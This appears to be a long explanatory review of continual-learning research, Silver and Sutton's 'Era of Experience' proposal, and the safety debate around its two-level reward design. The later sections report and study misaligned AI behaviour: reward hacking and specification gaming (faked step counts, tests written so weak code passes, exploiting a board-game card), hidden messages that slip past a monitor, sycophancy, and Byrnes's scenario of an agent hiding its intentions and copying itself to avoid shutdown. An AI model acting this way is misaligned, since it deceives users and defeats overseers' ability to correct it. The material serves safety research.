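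The third safeguard limits how far one step can move any weight. For each weight, the algorithm stores the largest recent correction, which decays slowly, and divides every new correction by it. If corrections are usually around 0.1 and a correction of 50 arrives, the divisor jumps to 50, and the weight moves by no more than the step size. Averaging over a batch would dilute such a large correction, but a streaming learner has no batch. The drawback is that the next few ordinary corrections have little effect, until the divisor decays.

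Each Stream-X algorithm used the same settings on every task, and often matched methods that use large buffers. Elsayed and colleagues also ran the ant on a floor that switched between high and very low friction every 2 million steps, for ten phases. Each time a floor returned, the streaming agent did at least as well as it had the last time. The performance of SAC, a standard algorithm with a buffer of a million steps, collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. The experiment does not show whether the streaming agent remembered how to walk on each floor or quickly relearned it.

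A second version learned the video game Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. It won about 45% of its games in the first 50,000 steps of a 500,000-step run and about 97% in the last 50,000. A physical robot also learned, over about ten hours, to face a given direction in a laboratory while people moved around and daylight faded.

These agents are still a long way from the lifelong learner described in the Alberta Plan. They have no world model, so they need more experience than agents that plan. Each Atari agent trained for 200 million frames. Most of their tasks come in episodes and do not change. The physical robot also used a frozen vision network that other researchers had pretrained, so only part of what it knew came from its own experience.

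### Larger networks and language models

Dohare and colleagues could not study language models systematically because a single training run cost too much. Their networks were small by current standards, and in their tests on scrambled digits, the larger networks lost less plasticity. The study therefore leaves open whether size alone could solve the problem.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. Hernandez-Garcia was also the second author of the *Nature* paper, so this is not a fully independent check. The team trained eight GPT-style models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on a repeating cycle of eight languages, giving each language 5 billion tokens before moving to the next. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and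 measured how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original.

Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters started to decline only after the seventh. The larger models first got better, since knowing other languages helps with a new one, and their later losses were fairly small. The slowdown was much milder than the ant's collapse. It also occurred when three of the smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

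The onset followed a rough formula, in which T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts and P is the number of parameters:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline. For a model with a billion parameters, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues (2025) had separately found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For 7 billion parameters the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues saw no consistent decline in such models at 2 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but the formula is based on much smaller models, and two of the eight fit it poorly.

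So the problem persists in larger networks, though it arrives later and does less damage at first. The evidence for a remedy is much weaker. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation as a possible remedy for language models but have not shown that it works. The method resets little-used units, which should help most if those units cause the decline, but in these models inactive units and loss of plasticity did not always occur together. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity with no continuing rise in inactive units. Cho and colleagues (2026) have tested a different method on models with over a billion parameters, but on only eight tasks, which may be too few for the problem to appear.

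How much this matters for an assistant that learns in use depends on whether the effect grows with the number of tokens read or the number of weight updates. The experiment did not vary the number of tokens per update, so it cannot separate the two. An assistant with a billion parameters that read 100,000 tokens a day would take about 49,000 years to read 1.8 trillion tokens. But the experiment updated the weights once per half a million tokens, so 1.8 trillion tokens amount to only about 3.4 million updates. If the assistant updated its weights after every token, as a streaming learner does, it would make that many updates in 34 days.

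## April 2025: the argument of "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

The Alberta group worked on how an agent could keep learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that the rest of the field would soon need such agents because learning from human data was reaching its limits. The eight-page paper has no experiments or equations. They wrote it as a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book that was still forthcoming in April 2025 (Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025).

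### Four premises

Silver and Sutton do not number their premises, but the argument rests on four:

1. Useful human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the sources good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will.
2. Imitation cannot pass what people know. Copying human examples makes a system competent at many things, but a theorem that nobody has proved is not among the examples.
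3. A learner outgrows any fixed method of making synthetic data, meaning training data that a program generates.
4. Only data that gets better as the learner gets better escapes these limits.

An agent's own experience can improve as the agent does. A stronger chess player reaches positions that a weaker one never sees, and can learn from them. Silver and Sutton conclude that experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually far exceed the amount of human data used in today's systems. They cite AlphaProof as an early sign. This DeepMind program started with about 100,000 proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

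The shortage of data and the limits of imitation are separate problems. If people wrote ten times as much, a system that copied them still couldn't prove theorems that nobody had proved. And if imitation could produce new theorems, a shortage of text might slow progress without limiting how far it could go.

### Four changes

Silver and Sutton expect experiential agents to differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways. First, an agent's experience would be a continuing stream instead of separate episodes. Besides the health assistant, they imagine a language tutor that follows one student for months or years, finds gaps in the student's knowledge and adapts its teaching. A science agent might spend a long time looking for a new material, running simulations and suggesting experiments.

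Agents would also act on the world directly. A chatbot mostly exchanges text with a person, whereas an animal communicates with the same muscles and senses it uses for everything else. Silver and Sutton's example is a scientific agent that monitors environmental sensors, operates a telescope remotely or controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. They saw the beginnings of this in prototype agents that used a computer through the same interface as a person. Such agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

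The third change is that rewards would come from results. The people who rate a chatbot's answers judge its advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they think it limits an agent to strategies that the rater can appreciate. For example, a rater who dislikes the look of a strange cake recipe will teach the agent to avoid it, even if the cake is good. A grounded reward measures the consequences of an action. People can still supply this reward, for example by eating the cake and reporting whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton also suggest letting users' feedback adjust which signals count toward the reward, a proposal that critics consider unsafe.

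Finally, agents would plan and reason in ways that people do not. Language models already reason by writing out intermediate steps, and a model that can read its own output can in principle carry out any computation. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for reasoning, and they expect agents to discover better ones.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues that an agent able to compute anything can still start from false assumptions. An agent that learned to reason from the people of its day might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, by God 1,000 years ago, and by Newton's laws 300 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. An agent could do something similar with a world model, by correcting its predictions whenever they turned out wrong.

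### Three eras

Silver and Sutton place the argument in a short history of AI. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning systems mastered problems that software could both simulate and score, including backgammon, chess, Go, poker, StarCraft II, the driving game Gran Turismo and solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. These were closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, and the methods did not carry over to open-ended ones.

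In the era of human data, developers trained models on large collections of text containing examples of a huge range of tasks. These models were far more versatile than any game program, and most of the field set learning from experience aside. The era of experience is supposed to combine this versatility with the game programs' ability to discover things.

Silver and Sutton think the field lost that ability when language models took over. AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, but in their view a system that learns from human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. They connect the loss to the parts of reinforcement learning that developers stopped using. Because people rated the answers, developers had less need for a value function. Human examples gave the models a good idea of what to do, so the models explored less. Reasoning in human terms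 also reduced the need for world models and for planning in large steps, as in the Alberta Plan's example of a robot that learns to reach a door.

The eras overlap. AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, but it first learned from human games. Silver and Sutton illustrate the history with a chart of the share of the field's effort and computation that went into reinforcement learning, which they sketched rather than plotted from measured data.

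### What Silver and Sutton do not claim

Silver and Sutton see a role for language models. They write that imitation falls short "in isolation", and AlphaProof, their leading example, began with human proofs. They believe today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for all four changes. They also say an agent might use a language model's computations to choose its actions while planning. But when Sutton spoke with Patel later that year, he disputed that a language model was a good place to start.

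Because the paper's definition of learning includes adaptation in context, the era of experience could begin before anyone has solved loss of plasticity. Sutton's later, stricter definition would rule that out.

Until recently, though, even the best language models showed little of this adaptation on one demanding test. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play through the part used in the test once, and may need dozens to master the game. The models' scores stayed roughly flat and far below those of expert players.

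After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI reported that the model's average scores were above the median human's. In an October 2026 update, Epoch AI explained that Astra had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. A model shows learning if its tenth game is better than its first, and a high average alone does not establish this, because the model may simply have played better from the first game.

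### Is useful human data running out?

Silver and Sutton don't estimate how much human data is left, but researchers at Epoch AI have published two estimates. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

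The date moved because the estimated supply grew from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages were at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the supply of good text by five. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the supply by another two to five. The new estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

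How long the supply of text lasts depends on how developers use it. For a fixed training budget, a model performs best with about 20 tokens per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, over 200 times the size of Meta's Llama 3-70B. But companies often train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calls this overtraining, and calculated that the text would run out by 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they did so by a factor of 100. Meta had overtrained Llama 3-70B by a factor of 10.

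These forecasts make the shortage plausible, but Silver and Sutton's claim is only about data that can still improve a strong system in fields like mathematics. A model that already solves graduate-level problems will learn little mathematics from another billion forum posts, so the data useful to it could run out long before the 300 trillion tokens do. Useful data could also last longer than the estimate suggests, because the estimate covers only public text. It leaves out private messages, which are hard to use for legal reasons, as well as images, video and scientific measurements.

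Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep training larger models on the same text, and Epoch AI estimated that this would bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing before levelling off. It thought progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, which it expected developers to find. In a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the potential bottlenecks to scaling through 2030, including data, and judged that each could probably be overcome.

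Silver and Sutton's argument leaves out one of the new methods, which is to learn more from the same data. People become mathematicians after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model reads. A model that learned as efficiently could keep improving for a long time on a fixed dataset, although it might still have trouble getting beyond what the data contains.

### Can imitation take a system past people?

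The best evidence that an AI cannot surpass people by imitating them comes from Go, where AlphaGo Zero took less than 24 hours to overtake an identical network trained to imitate human players. But an imitator can sometimes do better than the people it imitates. If a thousand doctors each make the right diagnosis 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a model that learned to give their most common diagnosis would almost always be right.

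This works only if the doctors make different mistakes. If they all learned the same error from the same textbook, the model would learn it too. Silver and Sutton's agent from 5,000 years ago has this problem, because nearly everyone shared the mistaken assumption. Imitation can produce a system that is more reliable and much more broadly knowledgeable than any one person, but it has no obvious way to correct an error that everybody makes.

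Human data includes records of the world as well as people's opinions about it. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses by studying Tycho Brahe's measurements, without needing to act on the planets. A system that found an unnoticed pattern in old measurements would go beyond human knowledge without any experience of its own in the subject. Silver and Sutton's premise is therefore much stronger against copying people's conclusions than against learning from their observations.

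Evidence from today's leading models cannot settle the question, because their training combines both methods. OpenAI writes that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and attributes the model to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Do all fixed recipes for synthetic data wear out?

A learner has nothing more to learn from a program that sets random two-digit multiplications once it can solve them all. If the program instead sets longer and longer multiplications, it never runs out of new problems, but the learner still learns only multiplication.

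AlphaGo Zero's training, by contrast, followed a fixed procedure throughout, and its games kept getting better because the player did. So it matters whether the learner helps make the data, not whether the procedure stays the same.

Developers can do the same with a language model by training it on those of its own programs that ran correctly. These programs are experience by Silver and Sutton's definition, because the computer that runs them is part of the agent's environment, though some people would call them synthetic data. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. That fits Silver and Sutton's view, because in those areas a program can often check the answer, and the check gives the learner new information.

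An agent can also run out of things to learn from experience. One that plays only noughts and crosses will soon have nothing left to learn, however long it keeps playing. The data an agent generates improves with its ability only while its environment still contains harder problems.

The four premises also do not show that agents need lifelong streams. They support training on data that the learner generates itself, and short tasks with checkable answers can supply such data. The case for streams depends mainly on two other claims, that some goals take months to reach and that circumstances change after training ends. Someone could accept all four premises and still conclude that it is best to train a model on millions of short tasks and then freeze its weights.

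### Has progress slowed?

Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but cited no measurement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, offers a rough check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, from earlier models. The earlier models are closer to what Silver and Sutton had in mind, although developers trained them on human ratings too. The earlier models' best scores rose by about 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025, with no sign of a slowdown at the end. The leading score barely moved in the first year and rose by about 11 points in the second. Progress per dollar could still have slowed, since developers were also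 spending much more on training, but the index does not measure that.

Reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024. When Silver and Sutton's paper came out in April 2025, the leading score was 147, from OpenAI's o3. By September 2026 it was 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the older trend had continued, it would have been about 145.

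AI progress as a whole did not slow down after April 2025. This does not refute Silver and Sutton, who predicted a slowdown only for systems that learn from human data alone. Epoch AI has counted every new model since early 2025 as a reasoning model, so there are no new non-reasoning models to compare them with.

### How much of the gain came from reinforcement learning?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data on four measures of ability, then tested how well each predicted the following months. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times faster afterwards. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement fine-tuning. If this caused the faster progress, Silver and Sutton were at least partly right.

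Epoch AI's comparison cannot identify the cause, because developers made three changes over the same few months. They increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and gave them more computing power to do so.

There is some evidence, though, that longer reasoning alone did not cause the acceleration. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, which Epoch AI built from a benchmark called WeirdML, did not speed up, although one might expect longer reasoning to help there too. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI's researchers note that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This evidence is weak because the benchmark has only about a year of results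 from before reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning, then, probably accounts for a substantial part of the gain, but these data don't show how much. Silver and Sutton's paper is ambiguous about whether such a result would support their argument. They present DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, as a sign that the transition to experience has begun, but elsewhere they describe training a model to match answers supplied by human experts as a method from the era of human data. Much of the training behind reasoning models fits both descriptions, because the model generates its own attempts but people often wrote the answers used to grade them.

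The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

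## The proposed reward system and the case that it is unsafe

An agent that learns from the consequences of its actions needs a reward that measures them. Silver and Sutton list about two dozen quantities that could serve as the reward, from profit and exam results to hunger and energy consumption. They accept that an agent maximising one of these would not be a general assistant that people could steer towards whatever they wanted. So they sketch a reward that adjusts to the user, and add that other approaches may be possible.

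### Two nested maximisations

In the proposed system, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for one who wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. Users can also report how satisfied they are, and these reports fine-tune the network so that it chooses better signals and corrects mismatches between the reward and what the user wanted.

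Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation but do not write it out. Let x stand for the grounded signals at each step, w for the adjustable settings of the reward network, R_w for the reward it computes, and f for the user's feedback. There are then two maximisations, one inside the other:

Inner level: for a given w, find the policy with the highest expected R_w(x₁) + γR_w(x₂) + γ²R_w(x₃) + …

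Outer level: find the w whose policy brings the highest expected f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …

Nearly all the learning happens at the inner level. A fitness tracker that reports every minute sends about 10,000 readings a week, while the user might rate the assistant once in that time. The design is attractive because a little human input can direct a great deal of learning.

A footnote in the paper offers another reading, in which the user's feedback is the agent's single overall objective and the agent constructs the inner reward to help it get good feedback. The difference matters once an agent finds a way to cheat. In the nested version, the agent cares about the inner reward, and the user's opinion affects the agent only by changing w. In the footnote's version, the agent wants the user's good opinion itself. It would stop cheating as soon as cheating lost it more approval than it gained, but it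 would also have a reason to win approval by any means that worked.

### A fitness assistant that cheats

Suppose a user asks for help with fitness and the reward network settles on this formula:

reward = 0.5 × steps/10,000 + 0.5 × hours slept/8

If the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for 7 hours, the agent earns 0.4 + 0.44 = 0.84. Persuading the user to walk another 2,000 steps would add 0.1. But if the agent makes the tracker falsely record 30,000 steps, it earns 1.5 + 0.44 = 1.94. Faking the steps gains it 1.1, which is 11 times as much as the extra walking would.

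The user sees the absurd step count and complains, so the outer level lowers the weight on steps to w and gives sleep the remaining 1 − w. Faking now gains the agent 2.2 × w, and the honest improvement gains it 0.2 × w. Lowering w to 0.1 makes both gains much smaller, but faking still gains 11 times as much, as it would at any positive weight. A weight of zero gives the agent no reward for getting the user to walk.

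A neural network can do better than a weighted sum. It might ignore steps beyond 10,000, so that a faked day earns 0.94, no more than a day on which the user really walked that far. Faking the steps may still be less work than persuading the user to walk. The network might also count steps only when the user's heart rate rises with them, so that the agent would have to fake both signals. Both changes discourage cheating, but neither makes the reward depend on real walking. They may be enough for an agent of limited ability, because honest help only has to be the easiest way to score. A more capable agent may find cheating easy again.

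### When feedback can correct the reward

Feedback can repair a bad reward only if the user notices the problem, the agent cannot shape the feedback, and the harm is reversible.

A desk worker will notice a record of 30,000 steps, but probably not one of 11,000. Noticing a problem also gets harder as agents get better at finding strategies that people don't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a move AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players until they later recognised it as brilliant. In Go, the result of the game shows whether a strategy worked, but a user who gets baffling advice from a fitness assistant can judge it only by the tracker's numbers, which may be wrong.

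Agents already shape feedback without any deep planning. Language models that learn from people's ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear. An agent that could predict how ratings affect its own reward would have another reason to influence them. If it evaluated future outcomes by its current reward, it would have an incentive to stop the user from changing that reward. If it expected to earn whatever reward applied later, it would have an incentive to get the user to choose one that was easy to satisfy.

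A bad cake recipe wastes only an evening, but some bad advice is harder to reverse. Silver and Sutton also suggest that users report how much their headaches hurt, so that an assistant can improve the medication it recommends. If the assistant recommended a strong, addictive painkiller, the reported pain would fall and the user would be grateful, so for some weeks both levels of the design would favour the drug. By the time the user regretted taking it, the assistant would have learned from the feedback that its advice was good, and the user might be dependent.

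Farquhar and colleagues discuss what they call patching, in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward to stop it. This requires that someone can design a fix that removes the fault without breaking the agent, and that developers can switch the agent off and replace it before serious damage occurs. They think these assumptions are usually reasonable for current systems but may not hold for later ones that run critical processes.

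Silver defended the idea on Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He discussed the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the whole world with them. He said that a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would understand people's distress and happiness signals, and would switch to a different combination of rewards as soon as its paperclips began to upset people. Silver did not claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. His reply addresses the main danger of the original paperclip machine, a goal that nobody can change, but not the possibility that an agent could produce the happiness signals by other means.

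### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Byrnes has worked full-time for years on how to make reinforcement learning agents want what their designers intend. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents, rather than language models, will become the most powerful AI. But he thinks the design they propose would produce something like a human sociopath, which would cooperate with people while that served its interests and then betray them. He says nobody, including him, has a good plan for avoiding this.

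His argument starts with specification gaming, where the reward as written favours behaviour that the designers did not want. The standard example is a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners and scored points by driving its boat in circles while on fire. Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant could similarly take the tracker off the user and attach it to a paint shaker, or drug the user so that the tracker records more sleep. With enough power over the user, it could score higher still by forcing them to exercise all day. The Spanish tutor might steal money to hire more teachers, or bribe whoever marks the exam. The examples are outlandish, but in each case the reward as written is higher for the abuse than for honest help, so the user is safe only while the agent is unable to carry out the abuse.

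Goal misgeneralisation is a fault in what the agent learned, and it can occur even if the reward is right. A planning agent relies on its value function. Training makes this function agree with the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. Suppose a fitness assistant has learned over a summer that long evening walks lead to good outcomes. In January it recommends one, and the user slips on the ice. The reward never favoured walking on ice, but the value function still rated the walk highly because it was trained on summer walks.

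In that case the lower reward corrects the value function for next time. Byrnes is concerned about plans for which this correction comes too late, such as copying the agent to another computer or editing its reward function. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but their value function assigns a low value to taking it, so they don't try it. Some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable from the person's point of view, but a programmer who wrote the reward and expected it to determine the agent's behaviour would see it as a loss of control.

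The drug example also shows that the two faults can counteract each other, since the person is protected by having a value function that does not match the reward. Byrnes accepts that the faults could cancel out in an AI, but sees no reason to expect that with this design.

Nor does he think an agent would become kind by watching people. Someone who sees a man called Ahmed join a queue learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will queue only if they already want ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to social drives that are part of the human reward function. An agent without such drives would learn what people want in the same way that a hunter learns what a deer wants. (He exempts today's chatbots, because he thinks they get their behaviour mostly from imitating human text.)

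### Why finding and fixing faults may stop working

Reinforcement learning has often succeeded despite these faults because developers train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. In the boat race, they could add rewards for passing points along the course. Epoch AI did much the same in October 2026, when it banned the overpowered card that GPT-6 Astra had exploited in its board-game test.

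Byrnes expects this method to work for quite a while and then fail. A skilled planner prepares for obstacles, as someone does who packs a lunch because the cafeteria may be closed. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off if they see what it is doing will treat that as another obstacle. It might hide its intentions until it had gathered resources and copied itself somewhere the programmers could not reach. Early warning signs would not necessarily help, because developers would train away the visible bad behaviour, believe they had solved the problem, and carry on.

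This argument requires the agent to have an unwanted goal, to understand that people would interfere with that goal, and to be able to act to prevent this. The first two conditions seem likely in a capable agent with a flawed reward. The third depends on what the agent has access to and how well it is supervised. Byrnes says little about either, except to argue that containing a hostile agent as it grows more capable is a bad plan. He supports the argument by reasoning about how planners behave and offers no experimental evidence.

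As Byrnes understands the two-level design, its outer level acts like a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that select among possible reward functions. These might differ in the weights they give to 100 quantities such as body mass index, company profits or Facebook likes. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". In his view, a clever way of choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every available one makes a powerful agent dangerous. Nor does making the user's feedback the overall objective, as in the footnote, since the agent could get more of it by coercing or altering the user.

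The fitness formula above has the same problem on a small scale, since every positive weight on steps left an incentive to fake them. But that is only one formula, and Byrnes does not prove that every reward function in the design is bad. He challenges anyone to write one down so that he can show how an agent would game it. Silver and Sutton's reward network could be far more flexible than a list of 100 weights, since it can take in the whole history of an agent's interactions with its user. Byrnes also says he may have misunderstood the design. The burden of proof still falls mostly on people who want to build such agents, because they have not described a reward function that would be safe in a very capable agent.

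### The replies

Sutton had replied on X by the day after the post appeared, and Byrnes answered him there. Commenters under the post argued with Byrnes in more detail.

One respondent suggested that AI researchers would not worry about an agent forcing people to praise it, because while its values were forming it would be too weak to succeed and any attempt would earn it disapproval. Byrnes answered that a chess program soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but a good one later learns when to sacrifice it. He added that early humans had a reward function that suited their surroundings, and their descendants invented ice cream and video games, which trigger it far more strongly. He expects any learner good enough to run a company to explore just as widely.

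The same commenter thought Byrnes paid too much attention to specification gaming and too little to goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes replied that a continually learning agent corrects most of its own misgeneralisations. It tries a bad idea, gets a disappointing reward and updates its value function, as the fitness assistant does after the fall on the ice. This gives lifelong learning one safety advantage over a model with frozen weights, which repeats the mistake. Byrnes named two exceptions: irreversible actions, and situations the agent deliberately avoids and so never learns about. The commenter added that a sufficiently coherent agent would act to prevent any further change to its values, ending the self-correction.

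Another objection was that specification gaming makes an agent less useful as well as less safe. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown signs of reward hacking. If agents keep producing research papers that look good but are wrong, and programs that earn the reward but don't work, companies will have to solve the problem before they can build much more powerful AI. AI would then become safer as it became more capable.

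Byrnes doubted this. A company could give an agent the goal of earning a billion dollars and have a person press a reward button only after checking the bank account and waiting to see that nothing had gone wrong. He compared this to giving someone an addictive drug and being the only person who knows how to make more. He thought the method would work until the agent could seize the button, but would fail for AI safety research, because people can believe a wrong argument and press the button. His point is plausible for tasks where failure eventually becomes obvious to the buyer, which make up much of the economy. The method also depends on algorithms that can learn from very rare rewards, and he says nobody has invented them.

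One commenter, without committing to the view, said a sympathiser with Silver might concede that the sketch is incomplete but argue that alignment is a normal engineering problem. On this view, researchers will have time to try things and improve them before agents can do catastrophic harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. The two positions differ mainly over whether serious failures will come early and visibly enough for people to learn from them, and less over algorithms. Another commenter thought AI companies were not learning from the failures they had already seen.

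A commenter also suggested controlling agents whose goals nobody trusts, partly by resetting their memories so that they can't learn to defeat the safeguards. Memory resets suit language models better than the agents Silver and Sutton want, because an agent has no lifelong stream of experience if people keep wiping its memory. The commenter believed many other control measures would still work on an agent that learned continually.

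### Limiting how far ahead an agent optimises

Silver and Sutton want agents to optimise over months or years. Three months before their paper appeared, Farquhar and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the agent learns only from the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's opinion of how useful that action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

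r + γV(s′)

where V(s′), the value of the next state, comes from the agent's own experience of what followed. MONA favours the action with the highest

r + approval

where the approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In the chess example, capturing a piece earned credit because the program had found that it led to more wins. Under MONA it would earn credit because the overseer thought it a good move. An agent can still follow long plans this way, but it has no incentive to learn a plan whose value the overseer can't see. The approval is very close to what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement and blame for holding agents back.

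The method targets cheating that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later one. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. For example, if the program must say whether a triangle has two equal sides, all ten tests could use triangles that do, and a program that always answers "true" would pass. Ordinary training led the model to write tests like these, and it scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set that it never saw. The model trained with MONA scored lower than the ordinary one on its own tests and higher on the separate set. The result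 held across ten training runs of each method, although the experimenters had first told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

The second environment was about hiding information. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Agents trained with either method almost never triggered it, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality.

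The ordinary agent had learned to pass on applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year to spare as having a low debt-to-income ratio, but an English teacher with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change. They believe this was the first demonstration of such hidden messages arising in standard reinforcement learning on a language model.

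It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide anything. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still used tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the task ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both in, which raised its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over longer periods learned to block the camera, while an agent that optimised one step at a time did not. When the overseer's approval was inaccurate, the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to do the task at all. Even with very inaccurate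 approval, it did the task well without cheating when it looked a moderate number of steps ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues ran another test that bears directly on Silver and Sutton's proposal. Instead of having the overseer judge each loan summary in advance, they had a frozen model read the summary and make the loan decision, then used the outcome of that decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary, so the extra information about consequences brought back the kind of cheating that MONA is meant to prevent.

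These experiments are small, and the language model tasks had only two steps. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. MONA also does not address cheating in a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that lists the expected answers to the tests.

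MONA's main drawback is that it makes agents less capable. If the approval matches an expert's value function, a MONA agent will provably do at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. It can therefore do better than an agent that only imitates the expert, but it would have had great difficulty finding the AlphaGo move that baffled the experts. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA, and propose it for much more capable agents.

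Byrnes finds the approach too limiting, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that general AI will probably need long-term goals. He points out that both DeepMind papers describe agents using strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton present this as a benefit, while Farquhar and colleagues present it as a hazard. Giving up these strategies for safety would remove much of the reason for building experiential agents.

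### Reward design as a research field

If long-term goals are unavoidable, the reward function has to be much better than any written so far. Byrnes asked Silver and Sutton to write theirs as pseudocode and let others look for flaws. In December 2025 he published the post *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, has also been cautious. According to IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, he called alignment "a non-trivial problem" for which he had no prescription, and looked to the human brain's reward functions for ideas.

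Byrnes also looks to the human brain for a solution. He thinks one probably exists because some people are both very capable and kind, and in his view their brains run a form of reinforcement learning. He believes part of the brain's reward function makes empathy and fitting in with others feel good for their own sake, although nobody knows how it works. An AI designer who understood it could in principle adjust the strength of each drive, for example by turning down the desire for status.

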